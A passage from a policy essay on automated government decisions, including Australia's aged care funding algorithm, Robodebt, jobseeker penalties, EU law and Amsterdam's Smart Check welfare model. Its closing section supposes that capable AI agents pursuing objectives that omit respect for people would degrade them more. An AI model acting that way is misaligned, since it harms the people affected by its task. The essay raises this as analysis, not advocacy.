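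Those 22,000 assessments came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The department hired a consulting firm, Taylor Fry, to review the trial data, and the firm's report is among the released papers. Taylor Fry considered whether the data was fit for building a classification system that would run alongside human funding decisions. It did not review the model, and it said its scope did not include whether the system would perform "sufficiently well to remove the role of a human decision-maker". It said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect anyone's funding, and urged the department not to rely on the firm's opinion alone.

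The firm also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the questionnaires on incontinence and depression, probably because few met the criteria for using them. Assessors rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. These gaps are a reason to check whether the finished algorithm underestimates dementia before removing the people most likely to notice an error, though they don't show that it does.

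Some opponents say the government never trialled the algorithm, while the department points to the 22,000 assessments. They disagree partly about what counts as a trial. The department tried out the questions and collected data with them, but that does not test how well the final algorithm sets funding when nobody can correct it.

### Complaints and reviews

Applicants have 28 days after receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider their level. According to *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, by the opposition politician David Batt, officials told the Senate that they had received 989 requests for review in the programme's first five months, compared with 170 in all of 2024-25. That is about 14 times the old monthly rate. Some of the increase is probably due to the programme being new and heavily publicised, so the increase is weak evidence of how often the tool is wrong.

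The published outcomes seem to conflict. Weisenberger gives a lower total of 834 challenges and says only 13% of completed reviews changed the result. Aged Care Guide, a consumer website, reports that the department upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. The success rate from these figures depends on which requests are included.

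| Requests included | Number | Share changed or set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that ended with the decision upheld or changed | 224 | 59% |
| Also those withdrawn or without legal standing | 541 | 24% |
| All 989 requests, including any still waiting | 989 | 13% |

The 13% figure may therefore describe all requests instead of completed reviews, although the counts could also come from different dates. When the department decided whether a level was right, it changed the decision more often than not. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case, so this is weak evidence of the tool's overall error rate. But it suggests that Weisenberger is wrong to conclude that a refusal "almost always stays no".

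A review can also succeed without anyone overruling the algorithm. A reviewer can find that an assessor entered a wrong answer or left something out, and the corrected answers may produce a higher level. If the answers are right but the rule itself omits something important, the reviewer presumably has to apply the same prescribed criteria and reach the same result.

### What the Ombudsman found

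In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began investigating complaints about the tool. In 2017 the same office had helped to protect Robodebt by leaving its doubts about legality out of its report. *Automation and Oversight in Aged Care*, the office's report of 26 October 2026, was much more direct. It found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, and called the lack of any way to resort to human judgement "not, in our view, satisfactory".

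EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the main findings, which were that public information did not adequately explain how answers produced results and that the department had failed to follow two recommendations the Robodebt royal commission made about automation. The commission wanted people to be able to challenge an automated decision and get a plain explanation of it, the public to be able to inspect the underlying rules and algorithms, and an oversight body to audit such decisions.

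Anderson said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official discussing the royal commission's recommendation had written in an internal email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could scrutinise it. Both descriptions make sense, because a regression equation is easy to inspect if you have it, but the public did not have it. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outside experts could use that information to reproduce a result.

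The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or establish how often it gave people the wrong level. The report supports the claim that the system lacks safeguards, but not the claim that the algorithm is less accurate than assessors were. The department replied that changes to the algorithm had drawn on more than 200,000 assessments from 2024-25 as well as the original trial. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

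Anderson recommended a law letting the officials who approve assessments substitute their own decision if the result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. HelloCare (2026) had dismissed that idea in June as "a modest administrative fix". The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also promised an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

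Separately, Parliament may restore the override through a bill introduced by Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson. A petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, says that the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

### The argument for a human decision

The case for a right to a human decision has five premises.

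1. A decision that greatly affects someone's life should take account of all the important facts about them, including facts that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.
2. The person is owed reasons that respond to what they said.
3. Somebody should be answerable for the decision.
4. Somebody should be able to show mercy when the correct result is too harsh.
5. Only a human official can do these things.

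If all five are true, a person facing such a decision is owed a human official who makes it.

The need for individual judgement is the strongest part of the argument in the aged care case. The assessor knows that the cleaner's daughter is about to stop helping, which affects what support the cleaner needs. The designers could, and probably should, add a question about exhausted relatives. But however many questions they add, someone will eventually have a problem that the form does not cover. If an official listens to that person but is not allowed to act on the problem, the person is not getting much of a hearing.

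One objection is that people generalise too. An experienced assessor who calls a case unusual is comparing it with remembered cases, and may remember them badly. But the assessor can notice that a fact matters even when no rule mentions it, and the current tool cannot. That difference supports letting someone overrule the result in unusual cases, though it doesn't show that a person should decide every case from the beginning.

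Giving reasons depends less on having a human decide. A program can print the answers that produced a level and show which changes would have led to another, while an official can write only "not eligible". But the tool currently can't give a reason why a fact outside its questions makes no difference, except that the rules leave it out. The cleaner might accept that as an explanation of what happened but not as a justification.

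Only a person can be answerable for a result, since nobody can question or discipline a regression equation. That person could be the minister or the official who approved the tool, not necessarily the one who handled the file. In Australia, it has become hard to tell who is responsible. When Weisenberger asked the country's medicines and medical devices regulator about the tool, the regulator said it was outside its remit because the tool determines funding, not clinical outcomes. Assessors can't change the level, and senior officials could not answer basic questions about the tool in the Senate. Requiring an official to sign every result would not help if that official had no power to refuse it.

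Mercy is the most difficult premise. If the cleaner has a right to extra help, giving it is justice, not mercy, so it seems odd to say that anyone is owed mercy. A better claim is that people are owed a system in which somebody has the power to be merciful. This is attractive when an agency is collecting a debt, because forgiving one debtor usually costs the public a little money. It is less attractive when the agency is sharing out a fixed budget, because giving one person more than the rules allow may mean giving less to someone equally frail who did not ask.

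The last premise is too strong, because software could give reasons, and better software might be able to take unexpected facts into account. A premise limited to current institutions is easier to defend. The aged care tool cannot detect when its own rule has missed something, so a person in the system has to be able to.

### The case for a well-calibrated machine

Aziz Huq, an American law professor, rejects a general right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq considers whether such a right would make decisions more accurate overall, whether people need it to take part and receive reasons, whether machine decisions take too little account of the individual, and whether they harm third parties. Huq concludes that none of these justifies a general right. Human decisions often fail by the same standards. Officials' thinking is also opaque, and the reasons they give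 may not be the ones that determined the decision.

Huq instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court. Predictions are calibrated if they are correct on average. For example, among people predicted to need 15 hours of care a week, the average need should be about 15 hours. Courts would deal with concerns about fairness, privacy and discrimination mainly by examining the tool, rather than by adding an official to each case.

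If a tool systematically gives too little to people with dementia, fixing it helps all of them, including those who would never have complained and so would never have had an individual review. But a calibrated tool can still be wrong about a particular person. Half of the people in the 15-hour group might need 10 hours and the other half 20. An accurate average doesn't help someone who needs 20 hours, particularly if the assessor can see that they need 20.

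The Australian tool has not been shown to meet Huq's standard either. According to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, experts scored the level of support people would need based on their assessments, but no studies show how well integrated assessments predict the services people use or what happens to them. The algorithm may also, according to the article, systematically give less funding than experts would. Without evidence of what people turn out to need, nobody can say whether the algorithm or the experts are more accurate. Anyone defending the tool on Huq's grounds should want that study done before assessors lose the power to overrule it.

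### How human officials compare

Human judgement can be extremely inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, analysed American asylum decisions. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain much of that gap. An applicant assigned to the stricter judge got a hearing and a human decision, but the outcome still depended largely on luck.

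Prejudice can also make officials less respectful. For *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services* (2019), Corrado Giulietti, Mirco Tonin and Michael Vlassopoulos emailed simple questions to more than 19,000 local public services in the United States. The response rate was 72% for emails signed with a white-sounding name and almost 4 percentage points lower for those signed with a black-sounding name. The replies to black-sounding names were also less likely to be cordial. People with black-sounding names would have fared better with a form that asks everyone the same questions.

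The aged care tool removes only some of this inconsistency, because assessors still choose how to record what they hear. Two assessors may disagree about whether the cleaner can wash "with some help" or "with a lot of help", and Eagar's example suggests that one point can be worth A$39,000. Assessors who think a level is too low may also be tempted to go back and make the answers sound worse. That would in effect override the result, and it would be harder to audit than an open override with a written reason.

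Whether an open override improves decisions depends on how selectively assessors use it. Suppose that out of 1,000 applicants, the algorithm gives 100 too low a level and everyone else the right one. Assessors notice 60 of the mistakes and correct them. If they also raise the level of 5% of the other 900 people, they create 45 new mistakes, and the total number of mistakes falls from 100 to 85. If they raise 10%, they create 90, and the total rises to 130. The override therefore reduces mistakes here only if assessors wrongly change fewer than about 6.7% of the correct results. But leaving a frail person without enough help is usually worse than giving someone a little more than they need, so an override could be worthwhile even if it somewhat increased the total number of mistakes.

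### Rationing

The department's best argument is that money for aged care is limited. Parliament of Australia's *Aged care service delivery* reports that an earlier Senate inquiry found more than 200,000 people waiting for a package or an assessment. In the example above, assessors who make 60 good corrections and 45 bad ones raise 105 people's levels. If each increase costs A$10,000 a year, the total is A$1.05 million, enough for 35 packages of A$30,000. Under a fixed budget, 35 people who have received no help would wait longer.

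Those 35 people have no assessor arguing for them. A rule protects them from losing out to applicants who are more persuasive, or whose children know how to write to a minister. Critics of the tool often overlook this serious point about equal respect.

But the government can ration care without making every individual result final, as long as the total stays within the budget. It could set aside money for exceptional cases, let assessors lower levels as well as raise them, and publish how often each organisation departs from the algorithm. If overrides exceeded the reserve, the government would at least learn that trained assessors often disagreed with the tool. The Senate committee went further and recommended that the government work towards ending the rationing of care packages.

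A limited budget also gives the government a reason to prefer a low estimate of need. The decision to remove the override came before a budget, which suggests, but is far from proving, that the aim was to save money. If the algorithm does fund people below what experts would recommend, banning the override hides the shortfall by recording the lower level as the person's need. It would be more honest to record the level the assessor thinks the cleaner needs and then say that the government can't afford all of it.

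### How people judge the same decision

Several experiments have kept the outcome the same and changed only who decided. Sarah Bankins and colleagues, in *AI Decision Making with Dignity?* (2022), asked people to imagine receiving various decisions at work from a manager or an AI system. People generally felt that the manager treated them with more respect. They also felt more respected when the decision went their way, and by some measures they preferred a favourable decision from an AI to an unfavourable one from a manager.

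A second experiment is closer to aged care. In *Medical AI and Human Dignity* (2022), Paul Formosa and colleagues varied whether a human or an AI made a healthcare decision, whether the result was good or bad, and whether the decision was a diagnosis or an allocation of resources. Participants saw AI decisions as more dehumanising overall. How respectfully they felt treated depended more on who decided when the decision was a diagnosis, and more on the result when it was an allocation. People who apply for home support may therefore care more about the level of support they get than about who set it.

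In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that participants thought human judges were fairer than AI judges, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions that were easier to interpret. The gap seemed to come mainly from beliefs that a human would be more accurate and thorough, rather than from doubts that a machine could hear or understand the parties. If so, evidence that an AI judge was accurate might reduce objections to it.

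These studies used imagined cases, and reading about a refusal is very different from losing help with showering. They also measured how respected people felt, which is evidence of dignitary harm but not the harm itself. They give fairly good support for hearings and explanations, and weaker support for the claim that a human must make the decision.

### Decision, review and override

People who demand "a human in the loop" may be asking for different protections. A right to a human decision means that an official decides from the start, possibly with advice from software. A right to human review lets the person affected ask an official to reconsider an automated decision. A power to override belongs to the official, who can set aside an automated decision without waiting for a complaint.

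| Protection | When it applies | If the answers are correct but the rule misses something important |
|---|---|---|
| Human decision | Before the person receives a result | The official can allow for it, unless the law requires them to accept the software's result |
| Human review | After the person asks | The reviewer can allow for it only if they may depart from the rule |
| Override | As soon as an official notices a problem | The official can replace the result |

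Australia's Aged Care Act already provides for a human decision and a human review. An official called an assessment delegate decides each person's level of support, and an applicant who is unhappy with it can have the department reconsider. But the delegate has to adopt the algorithm's level and the reviewer has to follow the same criteria, so neither stage helps an applicant whose daughter is about to stop providing care. Adding more officials at both stages would not give any of them the power to overrule the result.

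The arguments above support an override much better than they support a general right to a human decision. Software can set most people's levels if someone tests it against what people turn out to need. For decisions this serious, an official who knows the person should be able to replace the result if it ignores an important fact, and should have to give a written reason that others can check. This would keep most of the consistency the department wants, and it is close to what the Ombudsman recommended.

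The review route planned for January 2027 could provide some of this if its reviewers can depart from the prescribed criteria. Much will also depend on who can start a review. Under the existing reconsideration process, the applicant or a registered supporter must write to the department within 28 days. Someone with dementia and no family nearby is unlikely to do that, and the assessor may be the only person who knows that the level is wrong.

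## Legal limits on automated decisions and how well they work

An override helps only when an official notices that a particular result is wrong. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scheme wronged thousands of people in the same way, so those people also needed rules that bound the agency in every case.

### Seven limits and their costs

| Limit | What it prevents | Where it would have mattered most | Main cost |
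|---|---|---|---|
| No adverse step without evidence about the individual | Accusations without individual grounds | Robodebt, and the Dutch practice of stopping every allowance at a suspect childminding agency | Staff must check cases, and small debts may not be worth pursuing |
| A hearing before money stops | Refusal to hear an answer | Australia's penalties for jobseekers, described below | Some people keep money they are not owed until the hearing |
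| Reasons the person can use | Unexplained decisions | The Dutch risk score, whose indicators officials could not see | The agency may have to give up accurate but opaque models |
| Recovery in proportion to the fault | Indifference to circumstances | Full repayment of Dutch childcare allowances | Cheating carries less risk |
| Published rules | Demands that people could not foresee | Robodebt's first months | Some people may learn how to avoid checks |
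| Independent audit | Accusations that rest on a bias no single file reveals | The nationality indicator in the Dutch score | Fees, delay and access to sensitive data |
| A duty to stop and correct everyone affected | False accusations that stand after the agency knows better | Robodebt after the tribunal rulings of 2017 | Some refunds go to people who really were overpaid |

The rule on evidence has to cover suspending a payment or calling in debt collectors, because either can do damage before anyone has proved a debt.

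Hearings are expensive mainly because payments continue until the hearing takes place. The US Supreme Court accepted this cost in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which requires a hearing before a state ends someone's welfare payments. The court reasoned that an eligible person whose payments were stopped might have nothing to live on while waiting for a hearing. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let the government stop disability benefits before holding a hearing, partly because those benefits did not depend on being poor.

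Proportionate recovery weakens the deterrent against cheating, since a parent who risks only repaying €160 may decide to take the chance. But a much smaller penalty than the Dutch one can still deter cheating. If the agency catches one cheat in four, demanding four times the gain, or €640, removes the expected profit. The €8,000 demand in the earlier example is 50 times the gain, which would make sense as a deterrent only if the agency caught one cheat in 50, and only against parents who meant to cheat.

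Publishing the rules that determine what someone is owed carries little risk, because a person who changes their behaviour to satisfy such a rule is complying with it. The criteria for choosing whom to check are more sensitive, and an agency could reasonably show those to an auditor instead of publishing them. According to OAIC, the information commissioner's office, Australia's Freedom of Information Act already says that nobody may suffer because of an unpublished rule if knowing about it would have let them lawfully avoid the harm. That seems to describe the Robodebt recipients who confirmed the tax office's annual figure without knowing that the software would spread it across the year.

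An agency that used an unlawful method to calculate debts can recalculate them from proper evidence to avoid refunding people who really were overpaid, but it then has to pay for the checks it originally skipped.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The best-known legal limit on automated decisions is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a statute authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Benefits agencies normally rely on the statutory exception, for which Article 22 requires only "suitable measures" to protect people and leaves legislators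 to choose them.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for public agencies to avoid Article 22 by having an official make the final decision. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and SCHUFA argued that the decision was the bank's. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no way to get the score explained, because the lender could not explain it and the credit agency would not have to.

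After this ruling, a benefits agency that uses risk scores has to consider how closely its officials follow them. The ruling may not cover a score that only selects claims for a check, as in the Dutch childcare scheme, because a check may not affect someone seriously enough. The effect might be serious enough if the agency holds up a family's payment for months during the check.

In 2025 the same court strengthened the right to reasons in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court said the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a formula alone would not be enough. Centrelink's print-outs, which were full of acronyms, would probably not meet this standard.

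Article 22 controls who makes a decision but not what evidence the decision needs. If it had applied in Australia, someone who received a Robodebt notice might have obtained a review by an official, but the official could have averaged the same income by hand.

### The SyRI judgment

The Dutch government used its System Risk Indication (SyRI) in poorer neighbourhoods to identify people who might be committing fraud. The system combined records on work, tax, housing, benefits and other matters. Civil liberties groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI because it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

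The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate aim. But the government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then adapt their behaviour. As a result, neither the court nor the people SyRI selected could check how it chose them or whether it discriminated.

The judgment did not forbid risk scores, and the tax administration's score for childcare applications was not part of the case. A city that published its model and tested it for bias might meet the court's objections, and Amsterdam was already trying to build such a system.

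### The AI Act and the British changes

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Suppliers of such systems will have to manage risks, examine the training data and make human oversight possible. Authorities will have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and tell people that they are using it.

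These duties were due to start in August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending regulation postponed them days before the deadline. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the rules for the category that includes benefit systems now apply from 2 December 2027. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real".

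For benefit claimants, the Act's definition of AI may matter more than the delay. The definition excludes purely rule-based systems, so the Act would not have covered Robodebt or the rule that made Dutch parents repay everything. It would probably have covered the Dutch risk score, which did less of the financial damage.

Britain inherited Article 22 and has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. The Act keeps tighter restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health records central to disability benefits. It treats a decision as solely automated when no person has "meaningful" involvement in it, and lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful. The Act may change little for benefits,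 because a 1998 statute already let computers make benefit decisions.

A second British law from 2025, the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act, may affect claimants more. It lets the Department for Work and Pensions require banks to report accounts that receive certain benefits and appear to break the eligibility rules, for instance because the savings are too high. As with Robodebt's tax records, such a report is a good reason to question the claimant but not to assume a debt, because some of the money may be compensation that the benefit rules disregard.

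### Australia's unfinished reforms

In July 2023, the Robodebt royal commission called for a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework, which the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) strongly supported. In its October 2025 review of government websites, the OAIC said the department's work was still under way.

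The OAIC reviewed 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. Four disclosed that they did so but did not clearly explain how. Nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it in the information they have to publish. None had published a policy on automating decisions. The reviewers found outside evidence of automation at two of the agencies that disclosed nothing.

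The other 17 agencies may have had nothing to disclose, because an agency with the authority to automate decisions does not necessarily use it. The reviewers did not ask them. They looked only for what a member of the public could find with simple searches, and for most of the agencies, those searches did not show whether software was used to make decisions.

From 10 December 2026, privacy policies will have to describe the kinds of personal information that programs use and the kinds of significant decisions they make (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026, *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation*). From these policies, the cleaner will be able to learn that an organisation automates debt decisions, but not why it decided that the cleaner owes A$7,020.

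### Automated penalties for jobseekers

Many Australians on unemployment benefits must apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete other tasks. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, private employment companies set most of these tasks and record a demerit when someone misses one without a valid reason. People with five demerits enter the "Penalty Zone" if Services Australia finds they were capable of meeting the requirements. The first failure in this zone costs them one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. A third cancels the benefit, and they have to wait four weeks and apply again.

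Until 2022, officials had to impose the penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so that an official would also consider whether the penalty was appropriate, for example when someone who missed a morning appointment turned up that afternoon. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that the software still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, and nobody made the further decision that the law now required. This happened to 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024.

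The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which runs the framework, had drafted the amendment itself. Its policy staff thought its lawyers understood how the automation worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the amendment would do. The department believed the new wording merely reflected existing practice.

In the same law, Parliament also required the head of DEWR to establish a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on matters such as natural justice, transparency and bias. Officials drafted one but put it off after the Robodebt royal commission reported, because they wanted it to be consistent with the government's wider work on automated decisions. The delay left jobseekers without the protections Parliament had required. The Commonwealth Ombudsman pointed out that DEWR could have made the rules and revised them later.

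The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) gives unusually good evidence of the value of a hearing. Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures by people in the Penalty Zone and overturned 27% of them, about 4,900, after talking to the person. The most common reasons were a medical condition and confusion about the requirement, each in about a fifth of the overturned cases. In 7% of the overturned cases, there had been no failure.

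By the time of that conversation, the person's payment had usually stopped. People with fewer demerits get five business days to explain themselves before a suspension takes effect, but those in the Penalty Zone lose their payment at once. Services Australia's standard cancellation letter gave no detailed reasons. It said the person had no reasonable excuse and invited them, in small print, to call for an explanation.

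DEWR did better than Robodebt's managers at stopping unlawful decisions. Its head paused the cancellations in July 2024 and later reported them to the Ombudsman, but DEWR didn't announce the pause until February 2025. That month, Services Australia was still warning people that another failure could end their benefit.

Correcting the decisions went less well. By December 2025, 604 people had received an average of about A$1,445 each. DEWR decided to compensate only people who would have kept their benefit if an official had considered their circumstances properly. This is a common way to measure a loss, but some jobseekers had to supply information about events more than three years earlier. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the approach unfair because the agencies had made the error. Nearly half of the 964 people were Indigenous, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment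 service.

The problem may be much larger. The Ombudsman noted concerns about a separate power to cancel the benefits of people who do not get back in touch after a suspension, and cited an analysis in which The Guardian found that more than 300,000 people had lost payments illegally.

That power is one of two that DEWR brought back on 26 October 2026. The other lets officials suspend payments to people who refuse work. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan had promised that penalties would resume only when the department's head was satisfied that the software and the decisions complied with the law. The remaining penalties, including the one that affected the 964 people, should return in early 2027 with more human involvement. The Australian Greens objected to the whole plan in *Employment services “punishment without trial” is back*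 (2026). The timing alone is hard to defend, because the Digital Protections Framework is still a draft and penalties have therefore started to return before the protections that Parliament ordered in 2022.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build many of these limits into a risk score from the start. The city's investigators could demand welfare applicants' bank records and visit their homes, and about half of their investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would send fewer people to investigators and find more of the applications with real problems. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

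The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. The designers chose a type of model that shows how each characteristic affects the score. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, one enforcement officer would check whether a flagged application needed investigation, another would investigate, and an official from a different department would decide. The city also assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights, and trained staff not to rely on it too much.

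Before the model could affect anyone, the city ran it on about a year of old applications and had experts review those it flagged. The results were poor. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives percentages for this first version, and the table converts them to numbers per 1,000 applicants.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
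|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 530 | 346 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 33% | 40% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 44% | 26% |

Most of these measures suggest that the model treated foreigners worse. But a flagged Dutch applicant was more likely than a flagged foreign applicant to have done nothing wrong, so on that measure the model treated Dutch people worse. If two groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, an imperfect model generally cannot make all of these measures equal for both. Amsterdam chose to equalise the number wrongly flagged per 1,000 applicants, because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations.

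The data scientists then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones. For cases that had not merited it, they did the reverse. This removed most of the gap between the two nationality groups, but it widened the gap between parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not examined. The city also tested its own caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people.

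Smart Check then screened nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. Its bias had also reversed. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than foreigners, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

The model flagged too many people because its training data overrepresented cases that merited investigation. More than half of the past cases in the data had merited it, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this, but it found no such simple explanation for the reversed bias. Sources disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. If they did not, nobody can say how they would have treated those people.

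In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. Some of the team had wanted another year to improve the model. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Two readings of the pilot

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thinks the pilot shows that careful design cannot fix this kind of scoring. Amsterdam did almost everything that guides to responsible AI recommend, and the model still failed. De Zwart had warned that correcting the bias between two large groups could leave it in place for smaller ones, such as migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The deeper objection is to judging what people will do from data on past behaviour, and it would apply even to a perfectly balanced score.

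The other reading is that the safeguards worked. The city found a serious bias before the model could hurt anyone, tested it again in use, and stopped within months. Amsterdam's decision cost about half a million euros and exposed fewer than 1,600 people to a bad model. Robodebt's managers, by contrast, expanded their scheme despite a bad test result.

The evidence fits the second reading better, with one large exception. In March 2022 the Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients and their advocates, asked the city to abandon the experiment. It argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city had dropped some variables at the council's suggestion, but it went ahead with the pilot. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) later credited the council with "valuable input", although the council had asked the city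 to stop. The people the safeguards were supposed to protect could influence the model's design but could not reject the model.

It is also unclear whether applicants are now better off. The City of Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by its own measurements, were biased against women and Dutch people. It promised a report on their biases but has postponed it several times. In a letter to its council, the city promised to measure each year whether benefit recipients feel that they are treated with respect. The results would be useful whoever does the screening, because an investigation can be just as intrusive when a caseworker orders it.

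Smart Check passed a bias test on old cases and then failed with new applicants, so testing on old cases is not enough. The pilot does not settle whether a better score is possible. Transparency also requires keeping public records up to date. The Algorithm Register entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still lists better accuracy than staff among its advantages.

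### Delay and fraud

Legal limits on automated decisions seldom delay payments, because most of them restrict how an agency stops payments or takes money back. Critics worry that these limits slow down payments and let fraud through, but fraud checks are a more likely cause of delay. In Amsterdam, an investigation could hold up an applicant's first payment, so a needless one could make an eligible person wait.

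The more serious cost is that the agency keeps paying people it should not. If Australia had given every jobseeker in the Penalty Zone five business days' notice, it would have paid each of them for about one more week, or A$418 at the higher of the usual rates. Some 13,300 of the alleged failures stood after investigation, so the notice would have cost at most about A$5.5 million over 27 months, even if the government recovered none of it. People would have had a chance to explain the other 4,900 alleged failures before losing money they needed for rent.

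Considering each case individually costs more than giving notice. The Point (2026) reports that the government set aside A$44 million to repair the penalty system, much of it for human decision-makers.

Organised fraud is the hardest case for a notice requirement, because a criminal group can collect the money and disappear during the notice period. An agency should be able to freeze a payment immediately if it has evidence about that particular claim and gives the person a hearing within days. Under this rule, Toeslagen could have frozen the claims that used the two reactivated identification numbers without treating hundreds of other Bulgarian applicants as suspects.

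Some fraud will still succeed. If an agency suspects that the cleaner is working for cash but finds no evidence, it has to keep paying, just as a private creditor who cannot prove a debt has to go without the money. The public's loss in such a case is limited. The Commonwealth Ombudsman compares an unemployment benefit of up to about A$837 a fortnight with a poverty line of A$978 for a single adult, so an honest claimant has very little to live on if the agency guesses wrong.

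## What the cases imply for more capable AI

The Robodebt software could average a person's yearly wages over 26 fortnights, but it could not read a letter from that person. A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language, could read the letter, compare it with the law and write a reply. Whether this would have protected anyone would have depended on the goal officials gave the model and on whether it refused to use an unlawful method.

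### What agencies use language models for

Most government uses so far help staff with paperwork. In the first half of 2024, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency had about 7,600 public servants try Microsoft's Copilot, mainly to summarise documents and meetings and to draft text. The Guardian reported in January 2025 that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was using AI to sort claimants' letters and find the most vulnerable people sooner. The department had decided it did not need to tell claimants that it was using AI on their letters.

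Even a summary can determine the outcome of a case. If the cleaner writes three pages about a job that ended in December and the summary leaves out the date, an official who reads only the summary will decide without seeing the cleaner's answer.

Nevada planned to automate more of the decision. In 2024 it hired Google to build a system that reads transcripts of unemployment benefit appeal hearings and recommends a ruling to the official in charge. Gizmodo reported that the state expected the system to cut the time needed to write some rulings from several hours to five minutes. The official still decides, and knows more about the person than the Dutch staff who checked high-scoring applications did, but five minutes is too short to compare a draft with a full transcript.

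Suppliers already plan for customers who automate more than this. Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct*, part of its contract terms, requires customers to put strong technical controls on applications that make decisions or act autonomously. An agency that bought Microsoft's service to run a debt scheme would have to design those controls itself.

### The argument for expecting worse

The scandals suggest an argument about AI agents, language models that can take actions such as running programs and editing records over many steps.

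1. A system pursues the objective that officials give it.
2. Official objectives leave out respect for the people affected.
3. A more capable system finds more of the gains that this omission allows.

If all this is true, more capable systems will degrade people more unless something constrains them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted values formalizes a similar argument, but it assumes a machine that pursues its objective as far as possible.

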